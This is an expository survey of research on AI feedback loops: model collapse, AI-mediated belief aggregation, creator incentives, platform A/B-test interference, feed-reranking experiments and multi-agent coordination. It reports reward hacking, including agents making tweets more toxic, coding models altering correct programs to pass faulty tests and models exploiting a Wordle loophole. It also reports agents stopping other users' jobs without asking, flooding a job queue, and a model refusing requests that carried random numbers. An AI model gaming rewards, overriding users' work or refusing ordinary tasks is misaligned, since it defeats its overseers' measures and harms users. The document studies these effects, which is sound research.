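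Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the popular prediction that future models will become useless rests on unrealistic assumptions, but they take the disappearance of rare material seriously. It would barely change an average score. If 1% of a test set concerns rare subjects and the model's loss on those doubles, the overall loss rises by only about 1%. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that having a variety of models helps prevent this narrowing of ideas. But a study by Vu and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite, suggests that models that all learn from one another become more alike, even as they improve.

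### An AI that learns what people believe

People increasingly write what chatbots have told them, and chatbots then learn from that writing. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this loop with a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person makes one imprecise observation of some unknown quantity, then repeatedly adjusts their belief to a weighted average of the beliefs around them until everybody agrees. The ideal consensus is the plain average of all the original observations, and the learning gap is the distance between that average and the actual consensus.

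The AI then enters as follows:

new AI output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

new belief = (1 − β) × average of contacts' beliefs + β × AI output

A low ρ means the AI updates quickly, and β is how much a person relies on the AI. The weights in the AI's average represent how much of its training data comes from each group.

Suppose that two-thirds of people belong to a majority and one-third to a minority, and that people are five times as likely to have a contact in their own group as in the other. The majority's observations should have a weight of 67% in the consensus. Without AI they have 76%, because the majority mostly hears itself while the minority hears a good deal from the majority. If the AI trains on both groups in proportion to their size, the formulas give the majority these weights:

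| Reliance on the AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in both groups | 71% | 68% |
| 5% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 80% | 72% |

The AI brings the consensus closer to the ideal in every case except when it updates quickly and mostly the minority uses it. It then passes the majority's views on to the minority but passes very little from the minority to the majority. A slow AI does better because it retains more of its earliest output, from before people had influenced one another.

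Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this for strongly segregated societies. They ask whether some range of training weights would reduce the learning gap at every level of segregation in a given interval and for every pattern of reliance. Such a range exists only when ρ is above a threshold. The test is strict because one combination of segregation and reliance where the gap doesn't shrink is enough to fail it, so an AI that fails can still help in some cases. In the table, even the fast AI helps when both groups rely on it equally.

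The theorem also depends on the assumption that nobody learns anything new about the world after the first step, so the AI's old output never goes out of date. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's model, however, the chatbot loses half its value every round, so updating it slowly would make it much less useful. The threshold is a better reason to be cautious about retraining on people's reactions to AI than to retrain rarely on fresh facts.

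In the example, changing the training weights helps only under some conditions. Giving the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes the consensus worse than it would be without AI, and the harm grows as society becomes more segregated. Giving the minority extra weight can help if people rely little on the AI, but only at moderate levels of segregation. If the groups mix freely, the extra weight overcorrects, and if they hardly mix, too little influence comes back from the majority to balance it.

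Acemoglu and colleagues are more optimistic about local systems that each train on the people with first-hand knowledge of one topic. They conclude that these systems improve learning on every topic, and that replacing them with a single global AI worsens learning on at least one. This conclusion follows partly from the assumption that each local system already draws on the right people for its topic.

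### When original work doesn't pay

Even if a developer trains only on new human work, that work may become less varied. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models an AI company that must buy work from creators. Some creators are original, while others follow common trends and so share the same errors.

Suppose a creator makes work that nobody else duplicates, each unit of her effort is worth 1 to the company, and an effort of h costs her h²/2. The best effort for the two together is 1, where slightly more effort would cost as much as it is worth. But the company sets the price it pays per unit of effort, and she supplies effort equal to that price. At a price of 1, the company would make no profit. At a price of 0.5, it makes its highest possible profit, 0.25, and the creator does half as much as would be best. In a large market of identical trend-following creators,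 each does about 79% as much as would be best, because the best level of effort for them is already low. Dai and colleagues call this difference the originality penalty.

Dai and colleagues then assume that trend-following creators rely more on the AI as it improves, which increases the errors they share. More of their work can't cancel out an error that all of it contains, so if the company has only these creators, the model's precision (one divided by the variance of its error) has a ceiling. If the shared error has a variance of 1 and is present in full in everyone's work, the ceiling is 1. If reliance on the AI adds an amount equal to the model's precision to that variance, the ceiling drops to 0.62. A better model therefore leads to worse data, which they call the "curse of precision".

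The ceiling applies only if original creators leave, which is an assumption. They might leave if the market price fell below what they can earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues assume that the company pays every creator the same price and cares only about immediate profit. They acknowledge that a company able to recognise original work could keep paying for it. They propose an intermediary, like the organisations that collect music royalties, to bargain for all creators together and pay more for original contributions.

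Payment can have unwelcome effects too. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells both creators' work and AI-generated content. If the platform doesn't have to pay for training data, it must price a weaker creator's work so that people still buy it, or it may lose her and her data. If it does have to pay, she stays only to supply data, and all her customers buy AI-generated content instead. She earns more than she would without payment, but consumers are worse off.

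### Do people still answer one another's questions?

The programmers' forum Stack Overflow is the usual example of a declining source of human data. Activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to a 2024 study that *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises. In another study, Xue and colleagues found an average fall of 14%.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which questions disappeared. Basic questions about the programming language Python fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Because these are shares, the number of advanced questions has grown only if the total has fallen by less than 72%. Share also shifted from topics with many earlier posts to rare ones. The same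 analysis of topics for 2019 to 2022 showed no such shift, which makes AI a likely cause.

This is less alarming for developers who need training data than the total suggests, because people have mostly stopped asking what models can already answer, and the remaining questions are probably more informative. The supply of answers could be a bigger problem. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) followed Stack Overflow users it classed as knowledge consumers. Among them, 4,506 answered questions before ChatGPT's release but stopped afterwards, 2,802 continued, and only 611 started after the release. Some of the 4,506 would have stopped anyway, but the figures don't show how many.

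Other online communities have not seen a similar decline in posts. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts increased by only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities, too little to hide the declines that earlier studies had reported.

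Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Activity in different kinds of community was already diverging fast enough to produce "effects" as large as any in the earlier studies. For instance, posts in communities where people ask questions out of curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling at about that rate. None of the earlier studies, including those of Stack Overflow, had a comparison group that covered the same months and that AI couldn't easily replace. The decline at Stack Overflow is probably real, given how the mix of questions changed, but its size is uncertain, and it doesn't show that people in general have stopped helping one another online.

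### Feedback without retraining

User feedback can distort a model in small and obvious ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, which users often gave to friendly goodbyes. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes repeated the word over and over. This is reward hacking, raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose.

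A model can do the same without retraining, because its earlier outputs and people's reactions to them become part of its next input. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) named this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one of their examples, an agent writes tweets to increase engagement. It looks at its previous tweets and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

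A fixed dataset misses problems that develop through feedback, because its prompts stay the same whatever the model wrote before. For example, a model's first tweet may be harmless, with the problem appearing only after several rounds of reactions. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend running tests for more rounds of feedback.

Nobody appears to have repeated the tweet experiment with newer models, but related tests have found similar behaviour. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which one model repeatedly revised its work to raise the grade another model gave it. The grade could keep rising while the quality of the work fell. In *COBALT* (2026), researchers gave coding models feedback from incorrect tests, and even the latest models often changed correct programs to pass those tests. This failing is slightly different, because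 the models may have wrongly taken the tests as a guide to what the user wanted.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows most clearly why the length of a test matters. Models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. Two of the five models never cheated. The other three often needed several games to discover the loophole, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. If a model had a 10% chance of discovering such a loophole in any one game and always used it afterwards, it would cheat in 10% of games tested separately. In a series of ten, it would cheat in 41% of games on average, and in the tenth game 65% of the time.

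## Experiments on live platforms

A longer test shows how a model's behaviour develops, but studying how people respond to it requires real users and creators. Large platforms constantly experiment on their users. The standard method is the A/B test, in which a platform gives a random group of users a new version of its system and compares them with users who keep the old one. Because the groups are chosen at random, any consistent difference between them should come from the version.

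The difference in outcomes between the two groups in an A/B test predicts the effect of a full launch only if the version one person gets doesn't affect anyone else. Statisticians call such effects interference. A new ranking rule can cause a lot of interference, unlike a new font on the settings page, because everyone on the platform watches the same creators, and the creators compete for the same viewers.

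### A test that creators ignore

Suppose a video site wants to try a ranking rule that happens to favour clickbait. If the rule applied to all users, a creator who switched to clickbait would get 50 extra views per video. Each creator would switch only for more than 10. The site first tests the rule on 5% of users, so clickbait brings only 2.5 extra views and no creator switches. The test users see the same videos as before in a slightly different order, and they may well click more. When the site then launches the rule for everyone, clickbait brings 50 extra views and every creator switches.

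Testing the rule on more users doesn't help. Creators start to switch to clickbait once the test covers more than 20% of users, because 20% of 50 is 10. But a creator makes one version of each video for everybody, so both groups see clickbait. With half of the users in each group, the test compares two ways of ranking a catalogue full of clickbait, and the difference between the groups doesn't include the harm that both suffer.

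Creators also need time to adapt. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) gives this delay as one reason A/B tests reveal less about creators than about users. The other reason is that a platform can't easily put creators into separate groups without hiding their work from part of the audience.

### Gains at a rival's expense

A platform can instead randomise creators by applying the new rule to some creators' videos and comparing their results with those of the rest. A creator in the treated group would get the full 50 extra views from clickbait, so she would switch to it. But if viewers have no more time than before, those views come from her rivals. After a full launch, every creator switches, so nobody gains views and each bears the cost of 10.

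*Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Douyin wanted to know whether high-definition livestreams would keep people on the app for longer, but it could only introduce the feature creator by creator. Suppose a viewer watches an ordinary video for 15 minutes and a high-definition one for 20, but always leaves after half an hour. High definition then adds nothing to her total. In a test with half of the videos in high definition, the high-definition videos get 16.25 of her 30 minutes on average and the ordinary ones get 13.75. The naive comparison shows a gain of 2.5 minutes, even though high definition only shifted viewing time away from the ordinary videos.

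Farias and colleagues correct for this by crediting each video with all the viewing time from that video to the end of the session. In the example, the remaining time is the same whichever kind of video comes next, so the corrected estimate is zero. In their realistic simulations, the error of the naive estimate was at least nine times the true effect.

An experiment on Weixin Channels, another Chinese video platform, shows that the naive estimate can even have the wrong sign. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, tested a new algorithm for promoted videos, which creators pay to have shown. They divided viewers and creators into three separate markets of equal size. One ran an ordinary creator-side test, one used only the new algorithm, and one used only the old. On one measure of viewers' responses, the new algorithm did significantly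 better than the old in the creator-side test but significantly worse in the comparison between the other two markets.

In the creator-side test, treated videos made up half of the total but received 56% of the exposure, 27% more than the untreated videos. A full launch could not reproduce this gain for every video because it would not add any slots. The algorithm also showed treated videos to different kinds of viewers, which further distorted the comparison. Zhan and colleagues corrected for these problems with two neural networks. The first models how the algorithm chooses among competing videos, and the second predicts how a viewer will respond to the chosen video. The researchers then used the networks to simulate one platform where the new algorithm applies to every video and another where it applies to none. The results were close to the benchmark on all three measures tested.

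Both corrections deal with competition for viewers, but neither predicts what creators will make after a launch, because both work from the videos people watched during the test.

### Closing off part of the market

Platforms can also change the design of the experiment. The main options differ in how far they let the whole market respond:

| What the platform randomises | What the test can measure | Main weakness |
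|---|---|---|
| Users | How users respond to existing content | Creators ignore a small test, and a large one affects both groups |
| Creators | Whether treated creators do better than others | Their gains may be their rivals' losses |
| Creators and users, in closed markets | The effect of a full launch on a small market | Less content to choose from, and fewer users |
| Clusters, such as cities or language groups | The effect of a full launch on a whole group | Few groups to compare, and some contact between them |
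| Periods of time | Quick responses of the whole market | Slow responses carry over from one period to the next |

The third design would reveal the clickbait problem. If the video site puts 5% of its creators and 5% of its users in a closed market, each creator has about as many viewers as before, and the new rule applies to all of those viewers. Clickbait then adds about 50 views, and creators switch to it if they notice the change and expect it to last. The site can compare this market with a second closed market under the old rule.

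But isolating viewers and creators in closed markets reduces viewing. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this loss at Snap by giving several closed groups the same algorithm, so that any difference came from the isolation. They looked at new and little-known posts, which such tests often study. Viewing time was 12.3% lower among viewers who could see these posts from only 10% of creators than among those who could see them from 70%, and the number of stories watched to the end was 19.0% lower. In a market with 2% of creators and 2% of viewers, the losses were 29.8% and 41.8%. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

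The likely reason is that the best of a few posts is usually a worse match than the best of many. Shen and colleagues describe the loss with the formula

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where p is the share of creators that remains and α depends on how rare excellent matches are. For completed stories, they estimated α at 9.2. Keeping the loss below 5% would then require 62% of all creators and viewers in each market, which is impossible because a test needs two markets. The formula also underestimated the damage in the smallest market, where it predicted a loss of 32.0% instead of the actual 41.8%. In a real test both markets would be equally thin, so most of the loss would cancel in the comparison, but the result would still describe a market with worse content than the real one.

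The same experiment provides rare evidence on creators. In the 10% market, creators received 32.1% less viewing time on new posts than creators whose work could reach 70% of viewers, and they submitted 2.4% fewer posts. In the 2% market, the figures were 46.3% and 3.6%. Creators therefore responded slightly within the two-month run. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) reports a response in the other direction at LinkedIn, where 5.26% more creators stayed active when the feed took their interests into account as well as readers'. Both results cover only how many people post or how often, not whether they changed what they make.

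If creators and users already form nearly separate groups, an experiment can assign whole groups to different rules without leaving users too little content to choose from. A platform with 20 language communities could apply the new rule to ten of them, but it would have only 20 cases to compare, even with millions of users. Zhan and colleagues could not use this design because the content markets at Weixin were too interconnected.

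A switchback design alternates between the two rules, so the whole market is under the same rule at any given time. It suits responses that appear and disappear quickly, such as a driver accepting a ride. In the clickbait example, a site that changed the rule every day would give clickbait an average of 25 extra views. That is enough to make it worthwhile, so creators would switch to clickbait, and users would see it under both rules. Periods of several months would give creators time to adjust to each rule, but then seasons, elections and rival products would change along with the rule.

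Interference can bias simple tests by as much as the effect being measured, but these tests remain popular partly because the alternatives give noisier estimates, as *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) explains. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and Liskovich, 2020) reports that the bias depends on the balance between the two sides of the market. A test on guests can be quite accurate when holiday homes are plentiful, because one guest's booking hardly affects another's, but the same test is misleading in a town with only three rooms left.

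### Measuring a platform's power

An A/B test asks whether one change is an improvement. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, ask instead how much a company could change people's behaviour if it wanted to. They define

performative power = max over actions f of { average over participants u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u) }

Here z(u) is what a participant does now, and z_f(u) is what the same participant would do if the company took action f. The participants can be viewers or creators, and the investigator chooses which behaviour to measure. Suppose the participants are the creators on the video site, and z is 1 for a creator who makes clickbait and 0 for one who doesn't. The test on 5% of users doesn't change any creator's behaviour, but the full launch moves every creator from 0 to 1, so the site's power is 1, the highest possible value.

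The definition distinguishes two ways a company can make its predictions more accurate. The company can learn, by fitting a model to people's present behaviour, or steer, by making their behaviour easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power can gain little from steering. The bank whose forecasts raised the default rate had considerable performative power.

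In one simplified market, two companies that offer perfect substitutes are enough to reduce each one's power to zero. But power can also add up across companies. Suppose a creator posts the same videos on ten equal platforms, each with a tenth of her audience. If one platform adopts the rule that favours clickbait, switching to clickbait would gain her only 5 views per video, so she doesn't switch. If all ten adopt it, switching would gain her 50, so she does. Someone who measured each platform separately would conclude that none has any power over her.

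Regulators can use the definition without deciding which companies compete in which market, a question that often delays antitrust cases against digital platforms. They also don't need to find the company's most powerful action, because the effect of any single action sets a lower limit on its power.

### Moving the first search result

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such a lower limit for Google without Google's help. They wrote a browser extension that 85 volunteers used between September 2023 and January 2024. At each search, the extension hid the results page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied one of several arrangements, chosen at random. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

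When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks that went to Google's original first result fell from 43% to 24%. The table shows how much of its traffic that result lost under each change:

| Change to the page | Searches included | Clicks lost by the original first result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap with the second result | All on Google | 44% |
| Swap with the third result | All on Google | 63% |
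| Add a shopping box | Those with a shopping box | 23% |
| Add a shopping box and advertisements | Those with a shopping box | 44% |
| Add both and swap with the second result | Those with a shopping box | 66% |

The extension could only remove boxes and advertisements, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding them by comparing pages with and without them. Only 3.2% of the clicks came from searches with a shopping box, so the last three figures are based on fewer than 2,000 clicks, spread over several arrangements. The estimates for swapping results on all Google searches are much more reliable. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted directly, but the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain when a result dropped two places.

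Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. If a search engine learned only from clicks, the data would therefore seem to support almost any ranking it used. Relevance still mattered, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there.

The experiment is relevant to a case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down the page and displayed its own in a prominent box. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate the possible effect on a rival that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those Google visitors arriving when it is among the top two results. If a change to the results page reduces those top-two clicks by an average of 53%, the rival loses 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its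 visitors.

The experiment measures only the immediate loss of visitors. A shop that permanently lost 30% of its visitors might buy advertisements, rewrite its pages or close, and any of these would change what people find when they search. The experiment couldn't capture these responses because 85 volunteers are too few for any shop to notice.

### Reordering feeds without the platform's help

Researchers have also used browser extensions to experiment on social media feeds. The extension intercepts posts on their way to the user's browser and sends them to the researchers' server, which reorders them before the user sees them. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to the method.

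Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked participants' feeds on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, *Science*, 2025). An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, which made up about a tenth of the posts participants saw. The study lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline, and 1,256 people completed it.

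In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. Participants then rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than the control group did. In the other, the extension added more of these posts, and participants rated the other party 2.48 degrees colder. The 95% intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first), but the two experiments support each other because reducing and increasing exposure had opposite effects. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, though not in the survey afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how much people used X or shared or liked posts. The researchers could not see X's full stock of posts, so they took the additional hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

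*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, tested whether such effects last by following 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Some moved constructive posts up the feed, and others added posts from reliable news sources or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, which would reverse two and a half years of its long-term rise in the United States.

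Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. But the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the earlier experiment on X had found a similar effect. By contrast, large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on polarization from showing posts chronologically or showing fewer from like-minded sources. Stray and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues in which switching X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds didn't change polarization. Polarization may therefore depend more on what the ranking promotes than on whether an algorithm ranks the feed.

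The alternatives changed daily use only slightly, reducing it by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit and increasing it by 19 seconds on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the extension added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

### Too few viewers to notice

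These experiments measure how users respond to different selections of existing posts. Suppose a political commentator has a million viewers, and 1,000 of them are in an experiment that halves the reach of angry posts. She loses 500 views, or 0.05% of her audience, and has no reason to change her tone. This makes the results easier to interpret, because the treated and control groups draw on the same supply of posts. But even a six-month experiment can't show what commentators would write if the whole platform used the new ranking.

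Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't estimate such effects, but expect them to increase the benefits. If constructive posts reached more people, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write them. But creators could also learn to score well on the classifier without being constructive, for instance by opening an attack with a few compassionate words, just as creators in the clickbait models add tricks that raise engagement. The experiment gives no evidence on which response would dominate.

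Full launches provide evidence on creators, such as how American newspapers responded to Facebook's 2022 change. But when a change reaches every creator at once, there is no randomly assigned control group.

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* proposes that platforms audit a new algorithm before launch by simulating creators who each make whatever the algorithm would show most. A platform could then use a closed market to check the simulation's predictions on real creators.

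## AI agents that share resources and markets

A platform can rarely test a new rule on a whole market of creators, but researchers can run this kind of test with AI agents. They can start 50 copies of a model, give them all the same message, and repeat the experiment with one sentence changed. In several such experiments from 2026, each agent's choice looked sensible, but the group wasted time, capacity or money because the choices were poorly coordinated.

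### A warning that emptied a road

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had agents commute. Every day, each of N drivers picks one of two identical roads. A road that n drivers pick takes

20 + 80 × n/N minutes

If the drivers split equally, everyone takes 60 minutes and nobody can save time by switching. If they all pick the same road, everyone takes 100 minutes. The average travel time is 60 + 160 × (p − ½)² minutes, where p is the share of drivers on either road.

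Fifty agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini without extended reasoning, played for 60 days. The prompt gave each agent its own record for the last five days and told it to consider how others might react to the same information. The researchers varied the daily message:

| Daily message | Agents choosing the previous day's quieter road | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min |
| Travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 min |
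| A tip naming the quieter road | 54% | 64 min |
| The tip plus a warning | 4% | 95 min |

The one-sentence warning said that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the quieter road might become congested. Nearly all the agents then stayed on the busy road, so the warning prevented the congestion it predicted, unlike the bank's forecast, which helped cause the defaults it predicted. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver on the busy road takes 95 minutes and could cut that to 26 by switching alone, so this outcome is not an equilibrium. Even after 100 days, however, agents rarely switched.

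Without any message, agents did the opposite and lost just as much time. After a slow day almost all of them switched, so the crowd moved with them. Both cases lost the same amount of time because travel time in the formula depends only on how far the split is from half and half.

Warning a few agents led to shorter trips than warning all or none. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when every agent saw only the travel times, 95 when every agent saw the warning, and 65 when five saw the warning and the rest saw the times. About 70% of agents who see the times pick the quieter road, compared with 4% of those who see the warning, so warning roughly 30% of all agents should split them evenly between the roads.

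### Who sits in the traffic

Ezaki and colleagues also paid 240 people to play in groups of 20, with a bonus for short journeys. Their journeys averaged 62 minutes whether they saw the travel times or the warning, the same as if they had chosen by coin flip. About half of people's choices followed the tip. Some people almost always followed it, others usually avoided it, and they tended to keep these habits. The agents hardly differed from one another. When the tip came with the warning, 98 out of 100 followed it on fewer than 10% of days. The variety among people may have kept them near an even split, though the experiment didn't test this separately.

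The researchers then mixed people and agents, and gave everyone the warning:

| Agents among 20 drivers | Average, all | Average, people | Average, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | 61.8 min | – |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |
| 20 | 96 min | – | 96 min |

With 15 agents, people did almost everything they could to balance the roads. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, for an average of 70. People found the quiet road without knowing much about the group's makeup. When a quarter of the drivers were agents, people guessed on average that 63% were. They probably just noticed that one road was usually fast.

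The number of agents partly correlated with the order in which the researchers recruited people, so the trend needs a replication, but it appeared in all eight sets of groups. If each agent had been driving for a real person, the people who delegated would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as those who drove themselves, a difference the group average doesn't show. Ezaki and colleagues advise developers to test whole populations of agents, treat shared messages as interventions, and report the burden on each kind of participant separately.

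### When every agent is right

The warning was a doubtful forecast, but accurate information can cause the same problem. The same team, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, simulated two computer servers. In their main test, nine agents each have one unfinished job and one last chance to submit it. Server A can process six jobs and server B two. An outdated status report still lists A as down, but every agent also sees a record of a job that A has just processed. The number of jobs completed is

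min(requests to A, 6) + min(requests to B, 2)

Sending seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A, so they completed about six and left B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but would be certain to succeed at B. However, it can't see what the others choose, and they are copies of it with the same information.

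Identical agents with identical inputs choose with the same probabilities. If they choose independently, their best strategy is to pick A about 74% of the time, which completes 7.4 jobs on average. To do reliably better, they need something that distinguishes them from one another.

The researchers therefore added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number. In the other, each saw a different one. Both conditions used exactly the same set of prompts, and only the grouping changed. The average number of jobs completed, out of eight, was:

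| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol seems to treat a high number as a reason to choose B. In a related test, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7, and chose it two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. So when agents get different numbers, a few of them choose B. When they all get the same number, the whole group shifts together. With a shared number, 17 of Sol's 24 groups sent every request to A, while the other seven sent most requests to B and completed only two to four jobs.

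Sol's agents sent 160 of 216 requests to server A when they had the same number and 158 when they had different numbers. The groups with different numbers completed about 40% more work, but testing one agent at a time would show almost no difference between the two conditions. This problem differs from that of models making the same errors, because here every agent is right about server A.

Giving agents random numbers doesn't always prevent crowding. Haiku ignored the numbers, and in a separate comparison Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one. Haiku agents spread out when a rule sent those with numbers below 0.22 to B and let the others choose, which raised Haiku's completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.33. The same rule lowered Luna's completed jobs from 6.25 to 5.25 because many agents that were free to choose also went to B. Telling Haiku and Luna that nine agents were competing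 didn't stop the crowding either.

In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), the same researchers gave groups an explicit target for how many agents should take part in a task. Agents that saw the same identifier all turned it into the same decision, while private random numbers brought the results close to independent draws. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that a prediction market in which agents herd towards early signals could also keep them from acting alike by delaying when it shows them the totals.

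Agents can also overload a resource without any shared message. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, and they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests and 117 jobs were accepted.

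### One agent each, or one for everybody

The driver and server games are simple, and most agents will have more complicated work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) builds 77 scenarios in four more realistic settings, where several users want different things from one resource. It compares a coordinator, which is a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has their own agent and the agents can message one another.

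| Setting | What users share | Measure of success | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent per user (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | An overnight budget for AI use | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
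| Clinic | A full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
| Personal assistants | A group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice the team's rate | – |

The causes differ between settings. In the research group, many agents did nothing. The share that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on work they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a measure of total output would reward behaviour that users would probably resent.

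The personal assistants' problem was mostly that they ordered before reading the special request. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. The order matched the request 56% to 68% of the time if the agent had read it, and 19% to 36% if it hadn't.

Messaging didn't always help the agents. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents succeeded 81% of the time when they could not message one another and 70% when they could, because they still had shared patient notes. When facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of Opus 5's failures, so missing information wasn't the main problem. The agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

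Specific instructions fixed much of this. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call, success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. Both rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator didn't have these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better. When the researchers reran the personal assistants' failed orders with no change, 46% of Opus 5's succeeded. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages raised this to 73%, while letting only one lead agent place the order made practically no difference, at 47%.

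A coordinator also isn't always an option, because two companies that share a computing cluster may not want one agent to see both of their plans. The comparison therefore measures how much the group loses by using separate agents, but it doesn't show that every group should merge its agents into one.

### Nobody's job

Agents can do worse as a team even when they share a goal and their users' wishes don't conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set two goals that can't both be met: catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Of 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must catch at least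 27 of them. Even if it treated only those 27, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine agents, a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. They measured the share of sepsis cases that each side's program caught. The team's program did worse by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

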